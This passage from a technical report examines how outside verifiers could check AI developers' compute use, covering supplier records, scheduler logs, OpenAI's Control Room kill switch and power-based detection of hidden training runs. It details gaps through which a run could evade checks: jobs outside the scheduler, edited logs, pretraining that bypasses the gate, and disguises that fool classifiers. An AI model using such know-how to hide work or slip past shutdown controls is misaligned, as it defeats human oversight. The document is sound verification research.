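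The suppliers' names would be more useful to a verifier than the totals, because each supplier has its own record of what it delivered. The verifier could ask every supplier what it delivered and compare the answers with Anthropic's declaration. But the list is incomplete, because the filing mentions other deals without describing them.

The filing does not give the number of chips, the share of each type or the amount of electrical power. Anthropic says it runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers. The $8.95 billion would have bought between 3 billion and 6 billion chip-hours if it had all gone on chips at $1.50 to $3 an hour. The gap of 3 billion chip-hours is enough for more than 400 training runs of 10^25 FLOP at the example's speed. The real uncertainty could be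 larger, because that price range is for Nvidia chips and Anthropic also uses Google's and Amazon's.

The commitments also don't show how many chips are in use. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft in an amended filing came to $276 billion. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as the suppliers deliver that capacity, and some of the contracts run into the 2030s. The commitments don't set an upper limit on chips in use either, since Anthropic buys extra short-term capacity when demand exceeds what it has.

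Power contracts can narrow the range. Epoch AI estimates that an H100, together with its share of the server and networking equipment, needs about 1,470 watts. The hypothetical fleet would therefore need about 147 megawatts for its computing equipment, and if the developer had a contract for 300 megawatts, the verifier would have reason to ask what the rest was for. An extra 1,000 chips would be harder to notice, because they would need only about 1.5 megawatts, and a large site could easily have that much to spare. Newer chips use more power each, so the verifier also has to know which types the developer has installed.

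### What outside estimates can show

Epoch AI has gone furthest in tracing AI chips from public information. According to figures Koopmanschap and Barten cited in July 2026, it had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Those 3.36 million chips would be enough for 33 fleets the size of the hypothetical developer's.

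To count Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI starts with the company's revenue. Nvidia has disclosed that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from its four or five largest customers. Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, checks the result against what each customer spent on equipment, and runs thousands of simulations to produce a range. The largest customers probably pay 5% to 10% less per chip than smaller cloud companies, so Epoch AI raises its counts for them by 3% to 6%. That adjustment alone is about ten times the error that the verifier could tolerate in the hypothetical fleet.

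Epoch AI has unusually good evidence for CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips. CoreWeave disclosed that it had 250,000 chips at the end of 2024, but for 2025 it gave only the electrical capacity of its data centres. Epoch AI converted the added power into chips by estimating which types CoreWeave had bought and how long it took to install them. It estimated that CoreWeave had about 520,000 chips at the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure was between 507,000 and 534,000. As a check, it calculated that the working chips should have earned $4.93 billion in revenue, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

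Even this range is too wide for a verifier. The same percentage error on the hypothetical fleet would be about 2,600 chips either way, and that many chips could perform 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. The published parts also don't add up to the published total. Epoch AI lists 249,000 chips from 2023 and 2024, 247,000 installed in 2025 and 79,000 waiting for installation, which comes to 575,000. The mismatch may arise because the 79,000 is in *H100-equivalents*, a measure of computing power in which one newer chip can count as two or more H100s. An error range reflects uncertainty in the inputs, so it wouldn't cover a mistake in the arithmetic.

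Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records a larger mistake that came to light in April 2026. Epoch had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" category, which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. A verifier that adds up many owners' declarations could make the same kind of mistake, so it would want at least two people to do the sum independently.

Estimates of who uses the chips are less certain than estimates of who owns them. In September 2026, Epoch AI published figures in H100-equivalents for five leading developers as of December 2025.

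| Developer | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.25 million | 1.74 million | 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.01 million | 1.58 million | 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 0.84 million | 1.19 million | 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.61 million | 1.00 million | 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.55 million | 0.62 million | 0.70 million |

The range is narrowest for SpaceXAI, whose chips were nearly all in two large data centres that Epoch AI monitors. OpenAI has disclosed its total electrical capacity, but the gap between the low and high figures for its chips is still more than 900,000 H100-equivalents. At the example's speed, that many chips could carry out more than 1,000 runs of 10^25 FLOP in a year. A verifier with access to invoices and serial numbers should get a far narrower range, but public information alone cannot show that a developer's count is complete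 at this scale.

### How little of the budget final training runs explain

A developer's released models account for only a small part of its spending. The rest could include an undeclared run, so comparing spending with released models is no substitute for counting chips.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on running its models for users. About $500 million of the research and development spending went on the final training runs of models it released. The other roughly $4.5 billion went on things such as experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. At $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for 2.25 billion chip-hours, enough for more than 300 runs of 10^25 FLOP at the example's speed.

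These are rough figures. The spending totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last three months of the year. Epoch AI also had to guess how OpenAI spread some research costs over several years. For GPT-4.5, one of the largest models in the estimate, it assumed between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s running for between 90 and 165 days. The top of those ranges gives more than four times as many chip-hours as the bottom.

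The pattern is similar at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research and development spending on computing when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. They warn that these are shares of spending, not of FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the remaining spending may have bought less computation than its share suggests.

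The argument over DeepSeek's costs came from confusing the cost of one training run with a whole budget. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a training cost of $5.576 million in its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at $2 each. Some commentators took this as the full cost of developing the model and compared it with the far larger budgets of American companies. The research firm SemiAnalysis replied that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips and had spent far more on hardware than the $5.576 million figure suggested.

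Both figures could be right. DeepSeek said in its report that its figure covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. If SemiAnalysis was right about the 50,000 chips, those chips could have supplied all the chip-hours in the published figure in less than two and a half days. So even an accurate figure for that run could have left outsiders knowing almost nothing about what DeepSeek's chips did for the rest of the year.

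A low share for final runs is therefore normal and no sign of cheating, but the remaining share is large enough to hide an undeclared run. This is another reason to require developers to declare experiments and abandoned runs. More detailed accounts would not remove that need, because a reserved chip costs the same whether it trains a declared model, trains an undeclared one, answers customers' questions or sits idle. Invoices and inventories can put an upper limit on how much training was possible, but only records of the jobs themselves can show how the developer used the chips.

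## Reading scheduler and job accounting logs

Most large AI clusters already record which jobs ran on which chips. Many teams share the chips, so the operator uses a program called a scheduler to decide who gets them and when. The operator keeps the scheduler's records for planning, billing and repairs. A verifier can use these records to go through the hypothetical fleet's 876 million chip-hours job by job and see how many are left over.

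### How a scheduler allocates chips

A researcher submits a *job*, which is a program and a request for a number of chips to run it on. The scheduler queues the job, ranks it against the others and, when enough chips are free, assigns it to particular servers, also called nodes. Two common schedulers are Slurm, which comes from scientific supercomputing, and Kubernetes, a more general system for running software across many servers.

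*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta used Slurm to schedule jobs on two research clusters, one with about 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips and the other with about 8,000. Slurm ranked jobs by their project's chip quota, how long they had waited and other factors. A training job usually needs all its chips working together, so Slurm started it only when every chip was available. A more urgent job could take over another job's chips once that job had run for two hours, and no job could run for more than seven days. If a job stopped because a server failed a health check, Slurm put it back in the queue under the same job number.

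Slurm can store a record of each job in an accounting database. A typical record includes the user, project, job name, servers, number of chips, start and end times, and final state, such as completed, failed, cancelled or preempted (stopped to make way for another job). The verifier can work out each job's chip-hours from the number of chips and the start and end times.

Kubernetes keeps much less history by itself. Its event records last only an hour by default, and a finished job's details disappear once someone deletes the job. To keep a year's history, the operator must export the data to a separate database, so the verifier needs to arrange this before the year begins.

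One training run can produce many records. Under Meta's seven-day limit on job length, a 30-day run would need at least five jobs, and failures would add far more records. Kokolis and colleagues counted 6.5 failures per thousand server-days on the larger cluster. At that rate, a run on 9,600 chips in servers of eight would fail about eight times a day, or more than 230 times in 30 days. The verifier has to combine the records of each run before comparing its size with the size limit. If the verifier kept only the latest record for each job number, it would lose the chip-hours of every earlier attempt.

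### Making the chip-hours add up

Every chip-hour on a known cluster has to go somewhere, which gives the verifier an identity to check:

installed chip-hours = declared jobs + idle + failed + reserved + maintenance + residual

Idle chips are available but have no job. Failed time is time spent on jobs that ended in an error and that the developer does not count towards any declared run. Reserved chips are waiting for a particular team or a large job, and chips in maintenance are out of service. The residual is whatever remains. Scher and Thiergart describe this kind of compute accounting, in which data centres keep a register of their chips' activities that the verifier can check.

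With invented shares, the hypothetical fleet's year might look like this:

| Category | Share | Chip-hours | Equivalent runs of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared jobs | 85% | 744.6 million | 107 |
| Idle | 6% | 52.6 million | 7.6 |
| Failed | 4% | 35.0 million | 5.0 |
| Reserved | 2% | 17.5 million | 2.5 |
| Maintenance | 2% | 17.5 million | 2.5 |
| Residual | 1% | 8.8 million | 1.3 |

The residual alone is large enough for one 10^25 run. Idle chips and failed jobs make up 10% of the year, enough for about twelve such runs, and the developer's records are the only evidence so far that those chips were idle and those jobs failed. The verifier should treat both categories as unexplained too until it has other evidence for them.

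The developer must also count each chip-hour only once. Many operators let low-priority jobs use reserved chips until the owner of the reservation needs them. If the developer counted that time both as reserved and as part of a job, the total would be too high, and the excess could cancel out a real gap elsewhere.

### What Meta and Shanghai AI Laboratory recorded

Two published studies show roughly what real logs look like. Meta's data cover 4 million jobs over 11 months of 2023 and 2024. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers March to August 2023 at Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had 4,704 A100s in two clusters, Seren and Kalos. Both datasets are now old, so a verifier shouldn't assume that the studies' percentages hold for a developer in 2026.

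Meta's larger cluster averaged 83% utilisation and its smaller one 85%. Even at 83% utilisation, the hypothetical fleet would have 149 million chip-hours a year left over, enough for 21 runs of 10^25 FLOP.

The published totals allow a rough check of the identity. About 24,000 chips over 11 months provide about 193 million chip-hours, and at the reported utilisation about 161 million of those should have gone to jobs. Meta's researchers report "over 150 million". The figures are consistent, but rounding could hide up to 11 million missing chip-hours, so a verifier needs exact counts of chips and hours.

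Most of the chip time went to a small number of large jobs:

| Cluster | Jobs | Share of chip time |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, larger cluster | Jobs on 256 or more chips | Over 66% |
| Meta, smaller cluster | Jobs on 256 or more chips | Over 52% |
| Shanghai, Seren | Pretraining (0.9% of jobs) | 69.5% |
| Shanghai, Kalos | Pretraining (3.2% of jobs) | 94.0% |

A verifier could have covered 94% of the chip time on Kalos by examining only about 640 pretraining jobs, out of about 20,000 jobs that used AI chips. Evaluations, which test a model's abilities, made up 92.9% of the jobs but used only 0.8% of the time. The verifier would still at least have to add up the small jobs by user and project and look into any large totals, because the remaining 6% of chip time on the hypothetical fleet would be enough for seven runs of 10^25 FLOP.

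Failures are harder to interpret. On Meta's larger cluster, 60% of jobs completed, 24% failed with an error in the program and 10% were stopped to make room for more urgent jobs. Hardware failures affected only 0.2% of jobs, but those jobs accounted for 18.7% of the running time, because large jobs are the most likely to encounter a faulty part. Most of that time still produced useful work, because jobs save checkpoints as they run and continue from the last one after a failure.

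A verifier that counted only completed jobs would badly undercount the real work. In Shanghai, about 40% of jobs failed, and completed jobs used only 20% to 30% of the chip resources. A month of successful training may consist almost entirely of jobs whose final state is "failed". For a large failed job, the verifier should check which run it belonged to and whether a later job resumed from its checkpoint.

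There is no normal failure rate against which to judge a developer's claims. On Meta's larger cluster, the rate moved between about 2.5 and 17.5 failures per thousand server-days within a year. A driver bug caused many failures at one point, and a batch of faulty network links caused many at another. Recorded failures also often rose when engineers added a new health check, because it detected failures they had previously missed. An unusually high failure rate is a reason for the verifier to ask for repair records, but it is weak evidence of a hidden run.

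The word "utilisation" also causes confusion because people use it for several quantities. Meta's 83% is the share of the cluster's capacity in use. In Shanghai, the median chip was busy 97% of the time on Seren and 99% on Kalos, by a measure that counts a chip as busy if it is doing anything. By a finer measure, only about 40% of the chip's processing units were active at the median. MFU differs from all of these because it counts only the operations a model requires. A verifier who used 97% instead of an MFU of 40% in the formula for training FLOP would overestimate the size of every run by more than a factor of two.

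### Where a log can have gaps

The most direct gap is work started without the scheduler. Engineers need to log in to servers directly for repairs and testing, and a program they start this way leaves no job record. The scheduler may list the server as idle or under maintenance while the program runs.

Counters on the chips provide a second record. Shanghai AI Laboratory read them every 15 seconds with Nvidia's monitoring software. The verifier should look mainly for chips that were active when the scheduler recorded no job on them. The opposite mismatch, a chip with a job but no activity, is common and usually innocent. The laboratory found that chips were idle for about half of one evaluation of a model's programming ability, because loading the model and preparing data took 29.5% of the time and running tests on the model's answers took another 19%.

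The monitoring software runs on the same server as the job, so an administrator who can bypass the scheduler can probably switch it off too. The node management controller is harder to interfere with because it is a small separate computer on the server's main board and works even when the server is shut down. It records restarts, temperatures and power use, and high power use can reveal a busy chip. Health checks also leave useful records. Meta ran them on each server every five minutes, and a server that failed one became unavailable for jobs until it had passed them all. If the developer says that 500 servers spent March under repair, the health-check log should show the failures that led to the repairs, and the workshop should have a record of the parts it replaced.

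Another weakness is that administrators can edit the records. The accounting data usually sit in an ordinary database, and someone has to be able to correct errors in it. That person could also delete a job or change its size. Operators routinely delete old entries to save space, so a missing month doesn't necessarily mean anyone hid anything.

Storage systems can help reveal a large run, because it has to save its progress in checkpoints. Suppose a 10^25 FLOP run trains a model with 290 billion parameters on 5.8 trillion tokens. In a common method described by the Shanghai researchers, each parameter takes 2 bytes, and the values used to update it take another 12, so a full checkpoint would be about 4 terabytes. Kokolis and colleagues found that larger jobs typically saved once an hour, which would add up to nearly 3,000 terabytes over 30 days.

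The developer may delete old checkpoints, so the verifier should ask for the total volume written as well as the files that remain. A run can save checkpoints less often, but it then loses more work each time it fails. A 9,600-chip run that failed eight times a day would almost never reach its next save if it saved only once a day. Newer methods can keep some copies in other servers' memory, though, so low storage totals don't rule out a run.

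A site may also have several schedulers. Shanghai AI Laboratory used Slurm on its Seren cluster and Kubernetes on its Kalos cluster. It had other clusters for fields such as autonomous driving and a separate cluster for serving finished models, none of which the study covered. If a verifier asked such a developer for "the scheduler log", it could receive an accurate log that covered only some of the developer's chips. The verifier can avoid this by starting from the chip inventory and asking which scheduler controlled each chip on each day. If a chip moved from one scheduler to another in June, its records in the first log should end when its records in the second begin.

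When job labels are vague, the log records the chip-hours but the verifier can't tell what they were for. The Shanghai researchers sorted jobs by the department that ran them and by details such as job names. Even with full access to their own organisation's data, they had to put some jobs under "other". A name like "test-final-2" gives little information, and a developer that wanted to hide a run could give it an ordinary name.

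Network totals can narrow down what such a job was. Servers that train one model together must keep exchanging results, while hundreds of separate small evaluations have little reason to communicate. If a thousand servers supposedly ran unrelated tests but sent one another large amounts of data, the label is probably wrong. Even traffic well below the network's limit can be a sign of training. On Seren, where pretraining took most of the chip time, the network cards were idle more than 60% of the time and rarely used more than a quarter of their capacity. Checking whether a particular job matched its label requires closer tests of the job itself.

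### Copying the records as they appear

The same operator runs the scheduler, the chip counters, the storage and the network, so their records are independent only in that different programs produce them and different teams often maintain them. A developer determined to hide a run could alter all of these records, but it would have to keep thousands of entries consistent.

Falsifying the records becomes much harder if the operator sends each one to the verifier, or to a party both sides trust, within minutes. Any later change would conflict with the outside copy. The developer would also have to settle on a false account during the run, before knowing what the verifier would ask. Where job names or project details are secret, the operator could send hashes of those fields and reveal the contents only if the verifier selects that job to check.

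Live copies also let the verifier check whether chips logged as idle are in fact idle, which is impossible with a log that arrives at the end of the year. If 6% of the hypothetical fleet is idle at any moment, that is about 6,000 chips. A 10^25 run lasting all year would need around 800 chips. If it ran on chips that the log listed as idle, checking one of the "idle" chips at random would have about a 13% chance of finding it, and 20 checks on different days would have a 94% chance. This assumes that the developer has no warning and that the verifier can reliably tell whether a chip is working.

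Live copying doesn't help if an entry was false from the start or was never made. To prevent missing entries, the developer would have to make registration a condition of running a job.

### OpenAI's Control Room

On 9 November 2026 OpenAI announced a system that does this for part of its computing. *Control Room: A central system to track and stop model workloads across our research infrastructure*, OpenAI's post, describes the system as a way to stop misbehaving models quickly and does not give checking declarations as a purpose. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* gives a detailed account.

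A research job first requests an identifier from Control Room. To get output from a model, the job sends the identifier with its request to an inference engine, which is a copy of the model running on AI chips. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it doesn't. A person or an automated monitor can withdraw permission at any time. OpenAI also requires an approved safety case, a structured argument that the work is acceptably safe, for every research job in which a model acts as an agent.

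OpenAI put the check in the engines because researchers write the code for individual jobs and change it constantly. Its research uses only a few versions of the inference code, so the check is easier to apply everywhere. When a job is stopped this way, its program may keep running but gets no more output from the model, according to the technology site CIOL.

A stop takes up to 35 seconds to work because the engines briefly store recent permissions to cope with the number of requests. That delay hardly matters for compute accounting, since even the whole hypothetical fleet would use fewer than 1,000 chip-hours in that time. The delay before someone decides to stop a job can matter much more. In the September incident that led to OpenAI's second pause, the training run continued for about two and a half hours after the first alert.

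Control Room's behavior when it breaks down matters more to a verifier. In that case, "all inference requests will be denied until Control Room resumes normal operation", according to the OpenAI post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new kill switch can stop 'rogue' AI models in 35 seconds*. Engineers call this *failing closed*. At the time of the announcement, this rule already applied to research on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company expected to extend it to the rest of its research within days.

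### Why a gate is better evidence than a log

A job can run without being recorded in an ordinary log. If the logging system breaks down for a week, the chips can keep working while the verifier loses that week's records. A gate that fails closed blocks output from any job that hasn't registered, and switching off the gate stops the work. If every route to the chips goes through such a gate, the absence of an entry for a job is good evidence that it didn't run.

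The verifier then has to check whether any job can bypass the gate. This is less work than reviewing millions of jobs, because the verifier can go through a list of chips and check what software each one is running. OpenAI says it continually searches for engines that lack Control Room or have it switched off. An outside verifier would want to run that search itself, using its own chip inventory.

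This gate covers only some kinds of work. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in Infostart's *35 másodperc alatt állíthatja le az elszabaduló AI-t az OpenAI új rendszere* (2026), it "connects every research inference workload", including data processing and the output that models produce for training and evaluation. It therefore covers the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning and the generation of synthetic data.

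Ordinary pretraining, by contrast, uses stored text, so it doesn't need output from an inference engine. Neither does fine-tuning on examples that people have already collected. Nothing in the published design would make either kind of job pass through the gate, although OpenAI may control them in other ways. A large pretraining run, which many of the proposed limits are meant to catch, could therefore bypass Control Room even if Control Room were working perfectly.

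The gate also leaves out the systems that serve OpenAI's customers. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that the company considers these systems more centralised already and has other ways to shut down models on them. A verifier would still need to check that this large group of chips was really doing work for customers.

Even for the work an identifier covers, the verifier can't determine from it how much computing a job used. A job can use several engines, each of which may be serving other jobs at the same time. The published accounts mention permissions but not chip-hour totals. To include these jobs in the chip-hour identity, the verifier would need to know how long each engine ran and how many tokens it produced for each job, and then divide the engine's time among the jobs.

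OpenAI's managers can use Control Room to check on their own researchers, but an outside verifier also has to consider that the managers, who control the gate, might be hiding a run. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent assessment of whether anyone could get around the gate. The evidence would be much stronger if each registration went straight to the verifier, if the verifier could confirm which code the engines were running, and if a similar gate covered pretraining.

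## Checking logs against power and other physical measurements

A developer that controls its job logs, chip counters and storage records could change all of them to hide a run, but running hundreds of chips without using much electricity would be much harder. Power meters and other instruments that the verifier owns therefore provide evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's software. The verifier can use their readings for compute accounting, which compares the computation a cluster did, or could have done, with the amount its declared jobs would require.

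Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this. In option A, the verifier counts how long the chips were active and assumes that the declared jobs ran efficiently. In option B, it estimates the number of operations from the power the chips used. In option C, it checks whether the activity it measures on each chip matches the pattern expected of a declared job. All three require the verifier to confirm by other means, such as re-running parts of the jobs, that the declared work took place.

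### Option A: counting active chip-hours

The verifier can meter the units that supply power to each server and count the hours in which the chips were working. It then calculates how many of those hours the declared jobs should have needed:

chip-hours explained = declared model operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed MFU)

Power meters would improve the accounts for the hypothetical fleet, where the developer's own logs were the main evidence that chips were idle for 6% of the year and in maintenance for another 2%. A verifier with its own meters could check both figures, which together cover 70 million chip-hours. It could not check the 4% attributed to failed jobs in the same way, because a chip uses power whether or not its job later fails.

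The weak point is again the assumed MFU. Suppose declared jobs appear to fill the fleet's whole year at 40% MFU, but the developer actually reaches 42%. The jobs would then need only 40/42 of the chip-hours that the verifier allows for them, leaving about 4.8%, or 42 million chip-hours, free. The developer could use these for about six undeclared runs of 10^25 FLOP, and the verifier's accounts would still balance. To keep the error below 3.5 million chip-hours, the verifier would have to know the MFU to within 0.16 of a percentage point.

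Such precision is unlikely because, as Baker and colleagues note, utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. The verifier can narrow this range by looking at similar jobs on similar clusters or by modelling the job in detail, but significant uncertainty may remain.

A cautious verifier would assume the highest MFU the developer could plausibly reach. This leaves less room for a hidden run but can make an honest developer look guilty. If the verifier assumed 50% and the developer ran at 40%, the declared jobs would explain only 80% of the chip-hours, leaving 175 million unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help the developer reach the assumed MFU, but between rival states that would mean sharing valuable engineering knowledge.

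### When a residual means something

Nuclear inspectors have long dealt with accounts that don't quite balance. They call the difference *material unaccounted for*:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result is rarely zero even when nobody has taken anything, because every weighing and chemical analysis has some error. Inspectors therefore compare the result with the error they expect from the measurements. This works less well at large plants. If a plant handled 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1%, its accounts could be out by 80 kilograms, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a nuclear weapon.

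The same applies to chip-hours. Suppose the hypothetical fleet has a residual of 1%, with an uncertainty of one percentage point either way. The true figure could be anything from zero to 2%, so the fleet may have done no undeclared training, or as many as two runs of 10^25 FLOP. Even a residual of zero with the same uncertainty would not rule out a run, because the true figure could still be 1%.

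Random meter errors tend to cancel out across 100,000 chips and a year of readings. But if the verifier's MFU estimate is too low for one kind of job, it will be too low every time the developer runs that kind of job, and those errors add up.

### Option B: estimating operations from power

Option B avoids having to guess how long the declared jobs should have taken. The verifier measures the energy used and converts it into operations, then compares the total with what the declared jobs explain:

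total operations = energy used × operations per unit of energy

operations explained = declared model operations × (HFU ÷ MFU)

*Hardware FLOP utilisation* (HFU) is like MFU but also counts the operations a chip repeats to save memory, so it can be noticeably higher.

A training step has a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust its parameters and takes about twice as many operations. If the chip repeats the whole forward pass, it does four units of work for every three the model requires, so an MFU of 40% would mean an HFU of about 53%. The repeated operations also use power, so the verifier has to allow for them. If the verifier allows for a full repeat and the developer repeats nothing, the developer could hide extra work a third the size of the declared work. Baker and colleagues' strictest version forbids repeats, but that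 would make honest training much less efficient. Option B suits inference better, because inference normally has no repeats.

A bigger problem is that operations don't all use the same amount of energy. The amount depends on the number format, the values in the calculation, how far the data have to travel and the chip's voltage. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured the effect of each factor except voltage, using Nvidia A100 chips. Energy per operation varied by a factor of about 25, mostly because of the number format, but it still varied by a factor of two within a single 16-bit format. The same amount of electricity could therefore power very different amounts of computation.

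They then calculated how much hidden computation a perfect power meter could fail to rule out. Two limits apply. The first is energy:

hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty in the declared jobs' energy + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ energy per hidden operation

The second limit is time, because a chip that is fully occupied with declared work has no time left for other work. A larger declared workload loosens the first limit and tightens the second, so there is the most room for hidden work when the declared workload is medium-sized. In the worst case, the hidden work could equal 1.16 times what the chips could do at their peak in the declared number format. It can exceed that peak because the hidden work could use a faster format.

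That figure assumes that every uncertainty favours the developer at once, which may not be possible on a real machine. Kimpson and colleagues constructed an actual schedule that could hide at least 0.41 of the chips' peak capacity. With the strictest extra requirements, including re-running the declared work at the operating conditions the verifier observed, the upper limit fell to 0.059.

Even 0.059 would amount to about 1.9 × 10^26 operations a year if it applied to the hypothetical developer's chips. The verifier could then rule out an undeclared run of 10^27 FLOP, but not one of 10^26 or 10^25. The estimate came from the A100's built-in energy counter rather than an outside meter, and it is only a rough guide for newer chips.

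### Where to measure, and how to protect the meters

A few standard electricity meters can cover a whole site, but they also measure the power used by cooling, ordinary processors and network equipment, which the verifier has to estimate and subtract. A 10^25 run on 800 of the hypothetical fleet's chips would need about 1.2 of the fleet's 147 megawatts, and a change in the weather could alter the cooling load by more than that.

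Meters on each rack or server remove much of this uncertainty. Measuring each chip is more precise, but Baker and colleagues warn that it may require redesigned servers with a device between every chip and its power supply. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided a redesign by clamping a sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 card. Chips powered through a server's circuit board would need another kind of sensor.

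The verifier must also make sure the meters cover all the power. Baker and colleagues propose cameras, tamper-evident cases, and inspections for hidden cables and unmetered generators. Inspectors could also compare the readings with the size of the cooling and electrical equipment.

Developers also have reason to distrust the meters, which could reveal details of their models. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that used physical signals from chips to recover the design and even the weights (the learned parameters) of AI models. To limit this risk, inspectors could read the meters only on site and under the owner's supervision, as the IAEA does with some of its equipment. The owner could also open a random sample of meters to check that they contain nothing unexpected.

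### Option C: recognising jobs by their patterns

In option C, the verifier looks at how a chip's activity changes over time and counts the hours that match a declared job:

chip-hours explained = chip-hours with the expected physical pattern

Power use during a large training run rises and falls fairly regularly, because the chips use a lot of power while they calculate together and less while they exchange results. This pattern can also help with option A, because a technique that raised the developer's MFU might change the pattern. But Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to complete a declared job in fewer chip-hours while keeping its expected pattern, which would free chip time for something else.

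The verifier can look for these patterns by training a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to tell training from other work. Alternatively, it can record only the permitted jobs and investigate anything that looks different, so it doesn't have to predict every way to disguise training.

Both build on older work. Kimpson (2026) notes in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* that researchers had already identified programs on supercomputers from their power use, but had assumed that the operator wasn't hiding anything. A closer precedent is a 2019 study in which Gangwal and colleagues used processor counters to find secret cryptocurrency mining. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) explain in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that Gangwal and colleagues predicted miners might escape detection by limiting their activity, but would earn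 less.

Rahman and Tajdari applied the same idea to AI training, using nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp used outside measurements of electrical current instead. Kimpson also measured current, but gave his program only examples of permitted work. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested whether a single meter for a whole site would be enough to detect training.

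| Study | Data | Main result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy; 3.06% of other work mistaken for training | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings from one H200 | 97% accuracy on models the classifier had not seen | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 | At least 99.9% of training windows detected; one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work | All 188 hidden episodes detected |
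| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated readings for a whole site | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms | As few as 27% detected in five minutes, but at least 87% over a day |

The percentages in the last column are not directly comparable because each study tested different disguises. In the first two studies, they measure how well a classifier recognised a disguise missing from its training examples. Rahman and Tajdari's lowest figures come from disguises designed with inside knowledge of an earlier version of their classifier. After they trained it on those disguises, it detected all of them.

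### What the classifiers recognise

Gargiulo and Kulp found that training was easiest to detect when the chip updated the model's parameters. At that point the chip mostly waits for data from memory, so its power use drops briefly. Adding a check for this drop raised the detection rate for the hardest-to-detect disguise to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary full training.

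Rahman and Tajdari found that training on several chips was easier to detect than training on one, because the chips had to communicate. They detected at least 99.6% of disguised multi-chip training on servers with up to eight chips. That is encouraging for detecting runs on hundreds or thousands of chips, but the readings come from software that the operator controls. The method works against a dishonest operator only if the hardware can prove that the readings are genuine. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) explores a possible alternative that infers activity from how long calculations and memory access take, though those measurements still run on the operator's own chips.

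Kimpson's method depends heavily on its recordings of permitted work. When he left idle time out of the recordings, the system raised an alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. The verifier would notice such a failure immediately. But if the operator trains a model while the verifier records the supposedly permitted work, the system may learn to treat training as permitted and raise no alarm. The verifier therefore has to know what is running during the recording, which is difficult if it doesn't trust the operator.

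### False alarms across a large fleet

An error rate that looks small on one chip becomes a serious problem across the hypothetical fleet of 100,000. If Kimpson's rate of one alarm every 8.8 hours held for every chip, the verifier would receive more than 11,000 alarms an hour. At Rahman and Tajdari's rate, about 3,000 chips could look as though they were training at any moment, even if all of them were serving customers. That is more than the roughly 800 chips needed for a year-long run of 10^25 FLOP.

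The verifier can reduce the number of alarms by looking at chips in groups. A large run needs hundreds of chips to work together for a long time, while many false alarms should be brief and scattered. But some false alarms will occur together. For example, a software update could change the power pattern on thousands of chips at once, so the verifier would need to know about such changes in advance and record the new pattern.

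A single meter for the whole site avoids the need for a separate set of alarms for each chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham searched such a meter's readings for the rhythm of training, which repeats about once a second, and tracked it as it sped up or slowed down. A simpler test that looked for a fixed rhythm detected 98% of runs when the rhythm was steady but only 23% when it varied substantially. Their method detected every run in both cases, but it needed at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

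In small experiments, the disguise that worked best against this test increased the computing needed to reach the same training result by 93% to 267%. But the site-level readings were all simulated, with the main job accounting for 90% of the AI computing load. Both the ordinary and the suspicious cases also included several small training jobs in the background. A run on 800 of 100,000 chips would resemble those background jobs more than the main job, so the 96% detection rate is weak evidence that the test would detect it.

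The test can also give a false positive when other machinery draws power in a similar rhythm. Batteries between the meter and the chips can smooth out the pattern. Data centres have a legitimate reason to do this, because rapid swings in demand cause problems for the electricity grid.

### Why reinforcement learning is harder to recognise

All these methods become less useful as developers do more reinforcement learning, because producing the model's attempts at tasks is inference and can take up most of a job's chip time.

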